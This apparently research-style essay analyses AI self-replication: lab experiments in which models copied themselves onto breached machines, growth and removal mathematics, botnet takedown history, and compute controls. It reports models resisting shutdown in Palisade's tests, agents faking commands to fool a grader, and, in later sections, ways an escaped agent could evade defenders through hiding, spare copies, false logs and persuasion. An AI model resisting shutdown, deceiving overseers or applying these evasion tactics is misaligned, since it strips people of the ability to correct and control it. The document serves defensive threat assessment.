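Copies of Qwen3.5-122B could make further copies, but the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, each against a different target. Even a 6% success rate could sustain growth if each copy can make enough attempts. If a copy makes n attempts in its lifetime and each succeeds with probability p, its reproduction number R is n × p. At 6% a copy needs about 17 attempts to replace itself, and at 33% it needs three.

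In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Canadian machine with a single prompt. The model broke into the American machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers had equipped every machine with a suitable GPU, planted a flaw in each of the three targets, and arranged for each copy to find the next target. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines on the real internet would be the main bottleneck, since few publicly reachable servers have the right GPUs.

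### A worm that plans its own attacks

A *computer worm* is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. The WannaCry worm of 2017 spread through a known flaw, and computers were protected if they had installed a patch released months earlier. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm that has no fixed method of attack. It uses an open-weight model to examine each machine and work out a way in.

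The worm gets around the shortage of GPUs by installing the model only on machines that have one. On a weaker machine, such as a networked household device, it installs only the agent program, which sends its queries to a model on a machine the worm took over earlier. Infected machines can therefore far outnumber running copies of the model.

Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines with common, realistic weaknesses. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended, by reading the published warnings about them. A worm like this could attack in the days between a warning and the patch, when every organisation that hasn't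 updated is exposed.

In *Import AI 467*, Clark gives the worm success rates of about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for then copying itself, or roughly 37% for all three steps together. The worm reached more than 37% of the network because a machine that resisted one copy could be attacked again by another. The 88% rate is partly due to ready-made copying tools the researchers supplied, whereas Palisade's agents had to work out the installation themselves.

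The worm spread from one infected machine to about 21 in a week, an average doubling time of 1.6 days. It probably spread faster at first, since a worm on a network of 33 machines soon runs short of targets. We can learn little from the prototype about how long an AI worm would survive once people were looking for it, because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding and built in features to contain it.

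### Copies on cheap devices

A model that could spread without GPUs could run on far more devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether a model could spread across internet-connected consumer devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

In their first experiment, they bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma 4, across them, because no single box had enough memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. At that speed, if an agent had to write 100,000 tokens to break into one more device and set it up, it would need about three days. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a replicator on such devices to have a doubling time of days. They also found that a nine-billion-parameter model could get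 a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

In the second experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested how an AI worm spreads. They set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted the worm on one, with instructions to copy itself to the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 is much larger than the models meant for such devices. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence.

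Only models too large for cheap devices have completed the copying so far. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The gap could narrow sooner if small models leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that when they did, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

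Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux project, rejected the headline claim. He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the researchers had told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the complaint that the controlling model ran elsewhere.

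The objection about the instruction to spread matters little for judging capability, since a criminal could give the same instruction. The missing password matters more, and Zhou and Freeman call their results an upper bound for this reason. The location of the controlling model is the most serious objection for recovery, because a worm that depends on a model in one place can still be stopped by shutting that model down. Saxton quotes the researchers as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", which is closer to Kurtzer's position than the argument online might suggest.

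### Has it happened outside a laboratory?

Outside experiments, nobody has publicly documented an AI model copying its own weights from machine to machine beyond human control. Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical in October 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not copy themselves. By the end of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate unprompted in its evaluations. However, Air and colleagues cite the institute's finding that models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

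In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues still described such abilities as rudimentary and confined to laboratories. As far as anyone knows, replication remains confined to experiments, but a model that copies itself across four countries in an afternoon has more than rudimentary abilities, even though the targets were prepared.

It is also becoming less reassuring that these experiments used easy targets. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, though nobody was defending it and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Copies of these frontier models would need a great deal of hardware, but either model could install a smaller one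 on the machines it broke into, much as Claude installed Qwen.

AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had stopped doing so by 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### Copying against removal

Suppose that each running copy makes new copies at an average rate of b per day, and that defenders, owners or breakdowns remove each copy at an average rate of d per day. If there are N₀ copies at the start, the expected number after t days is

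N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t).

The number of copies falls only if d, the daily removal rate per copy, is greater than b, the daily rate at which each copy makes new ones. An average copy lasts 1/d days and makes b/d new copies in that time, so the reproduction number R is b/d and must be below 1.

Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days when none are removed, in line with Zhou and Freeman's expectation for cheap devices. The copying rate b is then ln 2 / 3, or 0.231 a day, so each copy makes a new one every 4.3 days on average. The population doubles sooner than that because the new copies start copying too. To shrink the population, defenders must keep the average lifetime of a copy below 4.3 days. At the average pace of the Toronto worm, the limit would be about 2.3 days.

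Getting just under the limit isn't much use, as the table shows for a population of 10,000 copies with b at 0.231.

| Removal rate d, per day | Average life of a copy | Time until one copy is expected to remain | New copies made meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 days | Never; numbers double every 22 days | No limit |
| 0.25 | 4 days | 486 days | 122,000 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 days | 134 days | 33,500 |
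| 0.5 | 2 days | 34 days | 8,600 |
| 1 | 1 day | 12 days | 3,000 |

At d = 0.3, defenders would have to remove more than 43,000 copies to get rid of 10,000, which would take 134 days. Starting earlier would save much of this work. One copy becomes 100 in 20 days and 10,000 in 40 days, and clearing 100 copies takes 67 days. Each day of delay adds more than three days to the removal.

When the expected number of copies reaches one, on day 134, the actual number may be different because copying and removal both involve chance. In the standard version of this model, there is about a 79% probability that no copies remain on that day and a 21% probability that a few do. Defenders who wanted to be 99% sure that none remained would have to keep going until about day 179. Even then, they would have dealt only with running copies. The equation leaves out stored copies because they make no new copies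 until someone or something starts them.

Most infected people stop being infectious without help. If an illness is infectious for a week, about a seventh of patients stop being infectious each day, so d is about 0.14 without any intervention. Quarantine and treatment only have to supply the rest of the removal rate needed to stop the spread. A running AI copy has no such natural end and lasts until its machine breaks down, its money runs out or somebody cuts off its access. TV boxes get unplugged and stolen accounts get closed, so d starts above zero, but it may not be high enough to matter.

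Recovered patients are also usually immune for a while, which is why epidemics die down. A computer cleared of an AI copy is as vulnerable as before unless its owner fixes the flaw, so another copy can infect it immediately. A worm that has run out of new machines stops spreading but still occupies all those it has already infected.

The model is too optimistic in giving every copy the same chance of removal. Some copies will be on machines whose owners never check them. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 copies are on machines where d is only 0.1, and that the copies they make end up on similar machines. In a month, those 100 grow to about 5,100, while the other 9,900 shrink to about 1,250. The effort fails even though the average removal rate on the first day was almost 0.3, well above b. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem on its own servers, where the last checkpoint to be shut down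 was one that hardly anybody was using.

The copying rate will also change. It may fall as the easy targets run out, or rise if later copies learn from the notes of earlier ones.

### Copies made before anyone notices

The Fraser criterion requires R0 × θ to be below 1, where θ is the share of transmission without symptoms. For an AI system, the counterpart of θ is the share of new copies that a copy makes before anyone detects it.

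Suppose a copy would run for 100 days if nobody interfered. With b at 0.231 copies per day, it would make 23 others, so R0 is 23. If defenders detect each copy after ten days and delete it at once, 10% of its potential copying happens before detection, so θ is 10%, about as low as for SARS. But R is 23 × 0.1, or 2.3, so the population keeps growing. A program that can run for months has a far higher R0 than SARS did, so it can keep spreading even when θ is this low.

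The 100 days make no difference to the result. If the copy could run for 200 days, R0 would double and θ would halve. The result depends on b multiplied by the time to detection, which is below 1 only if defenders find and remove the average copy within 4.3 days. The 4.3 days include any delay between finding a copy and removing it.

Ten days is a realistic estimate of how long detection takes. Air and colleagues cite the security company Mandiant, which in 2024 gave this as the median time organisations take to discover an intruder. A self-copying model might be easier to notice than an ordinary intruder, because it moves very large files and keeps the GPU busy. But companies that work with AI do both every day, and Palisade's agents varied how they transferred and installed the weights, so there was no single pattern to look for.

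Copying on TV boxes is slow enough to give defenders some days to respond, but in Palisade's chain across four countries, a new copy took 54 minutes. If each copy kept up that pace for the ten days before defenders detected it, it would make about 270 others. No plausible removal effort could keep up, and the spread would slow only when the copies ran out of suitable machines they could break into.

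## Finding and deleting copies on other people's machines

To remove a copy from a stranger's computer, people must find it, get access to the machine and make sure nothing starts it again. No AI model is known to have required this yet. Police and security companies have long done much the same, with mixed results, against *botnets*, networks of other people's machines that criminals control through malicious software.

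### Removing one copy

A running copy leaves traces because it keeps processors busy, exchanges data with other machines and may run up a bill. Defenders can trace its network address to an internet provider or a cloud company, which usually knows who the customer is. A stored copy leaves no such traces, so someone has to search the disk. Defenders who have the original weights can compute a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file, and look for files with the same hash. A match is practically conclusive, but changing a single number in the weights or encrypting the file changes the hash.

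Defenders also need permission or authority to act on the machine. Its owner may agree, a cloud company may close the account under its terms of service, or a court may issue a warrant. Breaking into a stranger's computer to delete a copy is often the same offence as the original intrusion.

Technicians can then shut the copy down with the same steps a developer uses on its own servers. An ordinary delete command only marks the disk space as free, and the weights stay there until something overwrites them, so technicians overwrite the file or wipe the whole disk, and do the same to any backups. Then they patch the flaw that let the copy in and watch the machine to check that nothing restarts.

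An AI system can be deleted completely from a single machine. A technician can overwrite the weights, then read the entire disk to confirm that they are gone. Overwritten weights don't grow back, whereas if an antibiotic kills 99.9% of a million bacteria, the surviving thousand can multiply and bring the illness back.

Users sometimes can't remove malware from cheap devices. NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre, found Android TV boxes with malware in a write-protected part of the *firmware*, the device's built-in software. The weights of a capable model would usually be too big to hide there, but a small program that downloads them again would fit. The safe remedy is to throw the box away.

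### The chance of missing one

Suppose 10,000 copies exist and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one. On average, they will miss 100. If each copy is found or missed independently, the chance of finding them all is 0.99^10,000, which is effectively zero.

| Chance of finding each copy | Copies missed, on average | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | effectively zero |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
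| 99.99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.9999% | 0.01 | 99% |

One missed copy can be enough to restart the spread. If copies double every three days, as in the earlier growth model, a single remaining copy grows back to 10,000 in about 40 days. A stored copy can also restart the spread whenever someone runs it.

Defenders can search again. If a second search also finds 99% of what remains, about one copy is left, and after a third there is only a 1% chance that any survive. This works only if the copies a search misses are no harder to find than the ones it catches. In practice, whatever hid a copy from the first search will often hide it from the next. If 100 copies are in a country whose government refuses to cooperate, three searches everywhere else will miss all 100.

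It is also hard to know how many copies are missing. Ecologists and epidemiologists estimate hidden populations by comparing two separate searches. Say one search finds 8,000 copies and another finds 7,500, with 6,000 on both lists. The first search found 80% of what the second one did, so it probably found about 80% of all copies, which puts the total at 10,000. Together the searches found 9,500, so about 500 are still missing. But a copy that is hard to find by one method tends to be hard to find by the other, which makes the estimate too low. Both searches may miss stored copies. No waiting period can rule out a stored copy, whereas two years without a case were enough to certify the end of smallpox.

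### Conficker

Conficker was a worm that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, records that Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 23 October 2008 and that the worm appeared on 21 November. Computers patched in those 29 days were safe from the first version, but about 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched in January 2009. By then a second version was also spreading through USB sticks and weak passwords, which the patch did not block.

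Every day, all the machines infected with the Conficker worm computed the same new list of 250 internet domains and tried to contact them for instructions. Conficker's author needed to register only one of these domains, whereas defenders had to block all of them. Researchers worked out how the worm computed the list, so they knew each day's domains in advance. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names then formed a working group to register or block them. They directed many of the domains to a *sinkhole*, a server run by defenders that accepts connections from infected machines and records where they come from.

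The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day, spread across the registries of more than a hundred countries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare but blocked most of the domains. It had made mistakes, and nearly a million machines had already received the new version, but the author largely lost control of the botnet.

Defenders contained the Conficker worm by taking over its control system, but they never fully removed it from the infected computers. The working group considered this its biggest failure, according to the Rendon Group. Dark Reading (2012) puts the number of infected machines at 6.5 million at the time of the takeover and 1.7 million at the end of 2011. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) studied the sinkhole's records up to September 2014 and found nearly a million machines still infected after six years.

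All these counts are rough. Internet providers often give a customer a new address every day, so the same computer can appear in the records many times. In 2009 the sinkhole logged 223 million different addresses, far more than the number of infected machines. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the different addresses logged each hour, which misses computers that are switched off but allows a fair comparison over time.

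In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year after their peak, so they halved about every 18 months. At that rate, reducing 6.5 million infections to one would take more than 33 years. The 37% is a net decline, because the worm reinfected some machines after their owners cleaned them. Cleaning at this pace would hardly slow AI copies that doubled every three days.

Several governments and industry groups set up national centres to tell owners that their computers were infected and help clean them. Asghari and colleagues compared six countries that had such centres, including Germany, Japan and Australia, with countries that didn't, and found no visible effect on how fast the Conficker botnet shrank. Internet providers may have ignored the warnings because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. Finland had consistently low infection rates, and its providers had been notifying customers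 since 2005, so a routine that exists before an outbreak may work better than a campaign started after one. But Finland differs from other countries in many ways, and the study can't show which of them explains its low rates.

Treating the leftover machines as harmless was a mistake. Conficker had turned off their Windows updates and antivirus programs, much as HIV damages the immune system that should fight it, leaving them open to other attacks. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole.

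### Using the malware's own controls

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm began encrypting files on computers around the world and demanding money to unlock them. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals, although Microsoft had released a patch in March. Each copy first tried to contact a long nonsensical domain and stopped if it got a response. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the domain and registered it the same day for about $11. New copies then reached the domain and stopped.

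Hutchins had not known that registering the domain would stop the WannaCry worm. It worked because every copy checked whether the domain responded and stopped if it did, so one registration affected all of them. It could not restore files that were already encrypted or protect machines that could not reach the domain. Within days other people had released versions without the check, so patching was still necessary.

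Police used a similar channel deliberately against Emotet, a botnet that spread through spam email and installed other criminals' malware. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took control of its servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The servers held the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since the previous April. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, foreign police replaced the malware on the servers with a file of their own, and infected computers downloaded it in their next routine update. The file cut each computer off from Emotet's operators but did not remove other malware.

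On 25 April the police removed Emotet itself from the infected machines, without having to visit the 1.6 million machines in person. This was about as close as anyone has come to deleting every copy of a program at once. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that Emotet was back by mid-November, when another botnet, TrickBot, was installing a new version on computers it already controlled. The police had cleaned the victims' machines, but the gang could still produce the program, much as H1N1 influenza could return in 1977 because somebody had kept the virus.

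Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, had no central servers to seize. Each infected device passed on the malware and a list of other infected devices. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent a file through this network that shut down the malware and replaced it. Many devices remained infected, though many people considered Mozi finished. In 2025 Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, counted an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day, not far below the roughly 17,000 that other researchers had found in 2022.

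The average Mozi infection lasted about two days. For the total to stay level, each infection must have led to about one new one in that time, so R was close to 1. Some of the new infections were probably in devices that had been infected before. The supply of vulnerable devices also kept growing, much as births and fading immunity give a virus new people to infect. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014, probably because somebody had connected a batch of old devices.

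Nobody seems to be operating Mozi any more. Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions or instructions, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022. They warn that its developers could still revive it.

An AI model that copies itself might be harder to stop this way than Emotet was, because each copy contains the whole model and does not need to contact a server for updates. The Toronto worm was more vulnerable, because shutting down the infected machines with GPUs would also have disabled its copies on weaker machines.

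### Malware that comes in the box

Criminals already exploit Android TV boxes like the ones on which Anthropic's researchers ran a language model. BadBox began as malware in the firmware of cheap Android devices, and the security company HUMAN observed more than 74,000 infected devices in 2023. The malware's successor, BadBox 2.0, infected over 10 million devices in 222 countries and territories. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) calls it the largest known botnet of internet-connected TVs.

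Criminals had often installed the malware before the customer opened the package, so the owner had no clean state to restore. Google improved Android's built-in malware protection and sued the operators in July 2025, but the infected boxes were uncertified models that lack Google's protections. HUMAN Security reported in June 2025 that more than a million infected devices were now contacting a sinkhole run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks such infections. Those devices, roughly a tenth of the total, were contained but still infected.

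During an earlier BadBox outbreak, German authorities ordered every internet provider with over 100,000 customers to redirect the botnet's traffic to a government sinkhole. The Record quotes the agency in charge, the BSI, as seeing no immediate danger "as long as the BSI maintains the sinkholing measure". Quarantine also protects others only while it lasts, though a patient normally recovers in the meantime.

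Zorz (2026), in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet*, reports that HUMAN disrupted a third version of BADBOX in November 2026 and that its operators had reused parts of both earlier versions, including a proxy network that researchers had exposed in 2025. The operators stored their programs on public code-sharing sites and kept backups elsewhere, so blocking one site did not stop the downloads. HUMAN linked the operation to a Chinese manufacturer, TXCZ, whose devices came with one of the necessary programs already installed.

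*A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals* (Arntz, 2026), published the same month, described a manufacturer, Videostrong, that had planted a backdoor in its own boxes and sold criminals access to them. Telling owners to install the manufacturer's updates is poor advice when the manufacturer itself planted the backdoor.

These botnets would also complicate the search for an escaped AI model. The boxes in BadBox 3.0 were used to rent out their owners' home internet connections through eleven proxy networks, which make a stranger's traffic seem to come from an ordinary household. Defenders who traced a rogue model by its network address might find only a TV box in someone's home relaying its traffic.

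In principle, the boxes could also run models. The Anthropic experiment used 15 boxes per copy, so 10 million boxes with the same amount of memory could hold more than 600,000 copies. The copy in the experiment needed days to do useful work. These copies would probably be even slower, because the boxes are in different homes and would have to exchange data over the internet.

### How far patching resembles vaccination

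Because a patched machine is no longer susceptible, the critical coverage formula for vaccines also applies to patches. Conficker kept spreading when about 70% of Windows machines had the patch. If the patch had blocked every way in, each infected machine in a fully unpatched population would have infected more than 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, others. The second version of Conficker had other ways in, so the patch was less than 100% effective and the true number may have been lower.

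A patch has big advantages over a vaccine. Engineers can often write and test one in days or weeks, copying it costs almost nothing, and it works as soon as the owner installs it. But a patch closes only one flaw. A worm may still get into a fully patched computer by guessing its password or exploiting a different flaw, whereas people who are immune to measles can't catch it by another route. An AI worm that looks for a new way into each machine would make any single patch less useful.

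Unpatched machines also tend to cluster, as unvaccinated families do. Many users of pirated Windows turned off updates because they feared one would disable their copy. Other devices, including many infected with Mozi, no longer get updates from their manufacturers.

Cleaning a machine, like treating a patient, slows the spread only if it is done early. Technicians can also patch the machine in the same visit, whereas doctors can rarely cure a disease and make the patient immune to it in one appointment. The bigger difference may be that people with Ebola know they are ill, while the owner of an infected TV box that still plays films normally has little reason to look for malware.

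### What helps the defenders

Copies of a model's weights are identical unless somebody changes them, whereas influenza mutates as it spreads and vaccine makers have to update their vaccines. The same hash therefore identifies every unchanged copy, and they all have the same weaknesses. Defenders used a shared weakness against both the Conficker and WannaCry worms. This advantage shrinks if someone retrains the model or compresses its weights to fit smaller hardware. Even identical copies can behave differently, because each agent also works from its own prompt and notes.

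The developer still has the original model and can run it repeatedly in an isolated network to record how it searches for machines and what its traffic looks like. The developer can also test detection tools on it before using them elsewhere. Virologists keep samples too, but they can't rerun an outbreak in people to see which quarantine works best. If the escaped model has open weights, anyone can do this work, including people who want to help it spread.

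The model's size matters most to how hard its copies are to find and delete, because relatively few places have the 63 or more data-centre GPUs that a 5-trillion-parameter model needs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, says that shutting down systems confined to data centres is relatively straightforward. If there are many copies on home computers or a botnet, it says, tracking the system down might be "effectively impossible". A model small enough for a home graphics card would be closer to the second case.

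Some agents spread by copying only their program and notes, and send their queries to a model that an AI company hosts. The company can stop such an agent by closing its account, although the agent may open another or switch to a different company. Closing accounts will no longer work once a freely available model is good enough to replace the hosted one.

### Checks on cloud customers and chips that need a licence

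An escaped model could rent more compute, so authorities could try to make renting harder. Barnett and colleagues propose *know-your-customer* checks, like those banks must do, for cloud companies, online financial services and websites where people sell their work. Cloud companies already ask most customers for payment details and can suspend accounts that break their rules, but strict identity checks across the whole industry are still a proposal. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. That year, people could still rent machines with eight top-end GPUs without proving who they were.

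Identity checks would stop a model that pays with its own money and a made-up name. They would do less against one that pays a person to open the account, and nothing against one that runs on stolen machines.

Another proposal is to control the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. An escaped copy running on such a chip would stop when the licence ran out, even if defenders had not found it. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but that, according to the think tank, they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. All countries with access to the most advanced chips would also have to agree to build in the technology. Chips without it would presumably keep working for years.

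Barnett and colleagues are more pessimistic about the hardware. They graded how ready various controls were in 2025. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, even if no one has put the control in place. "Low" means there is no working prototype.

| Control | Readiness in 2025 | What it could do about escaped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shipments of AI chips | High | Show who has enough hardware for a large model |
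| Inspecting data centres regularly | High | Find chips missing from the records |
| Monitoring or restricting use at the data centre | High | Detect or stop copies there |
| Chips that report their own location | Low | Find hardware that has been moved or resold |
| Restricting use through features of the chip | Low | Stop copies without finding them first |
| Monitoring or restricting home computers | Low | Reach small models outside data centres |

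The most developed controls cover data centres, where copies would be easiest to find anyway. Controls for the last row would also be the most intrusive, since they would mean either limiting what private individuals can buy or monitoring what they do with it.

### Could authorities shut down hidden clusters?

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR imagined a population of AI agents that run their own weights, earn money through fraud or legal work, and use it to buy or rent more GPUs. It found no decisive barrier to such a population becoming large. It also doubted that the authorities could shut the population down if the agents spread across many hidden computer clusters, using methods that human criminals already use to avoid the police.

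Rogue agents become easier to find as they multiply and do more business, because they leave more traces. Fraud may be hard to prevent, but sellers of large numbers of GPUs are fewer than potential victims of fraud and easier to regulate. Governments and companies could probably keep rogue agents away from most of the world's GPUs, and the agents' share would shrink as factories produced newer chips under tighter control.

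These replies are more convincing about large clusters than small ones. Agents could pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, or set up a fake start-up that orders them. Sixty-three data-centre GPUs at 700 watts each draw about 44 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few dozen homes, and an office building could supply that without attracting much attention. Suppose there are 200 such clusters, each with separate suppliers and accounts, so that finding one gives no clue to the others. If investigators have a 99% chance of finding each cluster, they have only about a 13% chance of finding them all.

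The evidence since then is mixed. Palisade's experiments showed that agents can now copy a working model onto machines they have broken into, which was much less clear in 2024. BadBox shows that a hidden network of millions of devices can come back after defenders have exposed it, at least when experienced criminals run it. But METR's spring 2026 report found agents weak at strategy and stealth, the abilities that 200 separate clusters would depend on. The report covered agents hiding inside AI companies, where investigators control the machines, so it is weak evidence about cases where investigators must first find the building.

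METR's doubt therefore seems justified for complete removal if the agents can keep their clusters separate. Keeping their population small looks much more feasible. That might be enough for recovery if the agents can do little with their remaining compute, but the authorities would have to keep looking for them indefinitely.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Unlike a car maker recalling a faulty car, the developer of an open-weight model has no list of who has it. Someone may download the file from the official site, pass it to a colleague and post it on another website, and none of these copies needs the developer's permission to run. Taking down the original page only prevents new downloads from that page. Releasing a corrected version doesn't remove the old one, because people can keep the file they have.

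In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but people who had the file could keep sharing it.

Even near-perfect cooperation would not remove every copy of a model. If a million people had downloaded it and 99.9% of them deleted it when asked, a thousand people would still have it. Most of them would have refused on purpose, including anyone who wanted to misuse it.

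Barnett and colleagues list three things a developer can do before releasing a model. It can withhold the weights of high-risk models, which needs no new technology. It could also design models that run only on particular hardware, or models that nobody can retrain for dangerous tasks, but both got the lowest grade for readiness. Neither would help with models people have already downloaded.

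## What changes when the escaped thing resists

An AI copy is easiest to remove when it does nothing to avoid deletion. Pathogens often become harder to remove during treatment, because drugs and immunity kill the vulnerable ones and leave the rest to multiply. An AI agent might go further by preparing for the response in advance. Several experiments have tested whether current models would do anything like this, and some people have overstated what the results show while others have understated it.

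### Resistance without a plan

In 1947 Britain's Medical Research Council began a trial of streptomycin, then a new antibiotic, in patients with tuberculosis of the lungs. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest. But when the researchers tested bacteria from 41 of the treated patients, they found resistant strains in 35, usually from the second month on. After five years, most patients in both groups had died.

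The drug selected for bacteria that were already resistant. Suppose one bacterium in ten million is resistant by chance, and a diseased lung holds a hundred million. About ten resistant bacteria are then present before the first injection, and within weeks their descendants replace the ones the drug kills. If resistance to a second drug is equally rare, only one bacterium in a hundred trillion resists both, so only about one patient in a million starts with such a bacterium. The Council's next trial combined streptomycin with another drug. Resistant strains appeared in 5 of 48 patients on the combination and in 33 of 49 on streptomycin alone.

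Viruses escape immunity in the same way. Scientists in southern Africa reported the omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 in late November 2021, and within about a month it was causing most infections in England. English researchers estimated that, 25 weeks or more after two doses of the Pfizer vaccine, people had about 63% protection against symptomatic illness from the older delta variant but only 9% against omicron.

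Natural selection favours the pathogens that multiply best now. It can't preserve a resistant strain for use after treatment ends, which is why combining two drugs works so well. People who run botnets can plan ahead and react to defenders, as Conficker's author did. The worry is that an escaped AI agent could do the same without a human operator.

### What planning could do to the numbers

In the earlier example, each copy makes 0.231 new ones a day and defenders remove each at a rate of 0.3 a day, so R is 0.77 and the population shrinks. If the copies hide by working at half speed, they make half as many new copies. If detection falls in proportion to activity, the removal rate also halves and R stays the same. But a processor at half load may look like any busy computer. If halving activity cuts detections to a quarter, the removal rate drops to 0.075 a day, R rises to about 1.5 and the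 population doubles every 17 days. Hiding helps the copies only if it cuts detection by more than it cuts copying, and even then the slower growth gives defenders more time.

*Waiting* is an extreme form of hiding. If a stored copy started running a year later, most defenders would have stopped looking by then. But a person or another program has to start it, and technicians can find a scheduled task on a running machine.

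Spare copies make a complete search less likely to succeed, for the same reason that many separate clusters do. Ordinary spread leaves patterns that help searchers, since one infected machine often leads to the next. An agent could avoid leaving such patterns by choosing hiding places with nothing in common.

*Deception* affects what the responders do. If a technician believes a false log showing that a machine is clean, the technician stops checking it and its removal rate drops to almost nothing. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR's team reviewed from the July attack, agents pretended to run one command while running another, to fool a grading program. An agent might also try to talk responders into waiting, and even a short delay lengthens the clean-up. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that larger models are more persuasive, and that training models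 specifically to persuade adds more than size does. However, its studies measured people's views on political issues, which is quite different from talking an engineer out of a shutdown.

Finally, an agent that sees how defenders are finding its copies could change its behaviour to avoid detection. Suppose defenders remove copies at a rate of 0.3 a day for ten days, and then the copies alter their network traffic and the rate falls to 0.1. If defenders need another ten days to recognise the new pattern, the population ends those twenty days 86% larger than it began. They would have to recognise it within about five days for the population to end no larger than it began.

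### Models that disabled their own shutdown

The best-known experiments on resistance come from Palisade Research. In 2025 Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

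Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the user's message told them to allow a shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2% of runs, but Grok 4 resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the message said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

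Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports nearly the opposite for Grok 4, whose rate of resisting shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The results probably differ because of where the instruction was placed. Palisade tried it both in the user's message and in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it.

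In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda proposed that ambiguous instructions, rather than a wish to survive, could explain why models resist shutdown. They built a test similar to Palisade's for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's because they counted only an immediate call for the next task as compliance. A model that first tried to save its answers therefore failed, even if it shut down a moment later.

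| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and the model should keep calling for the next task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

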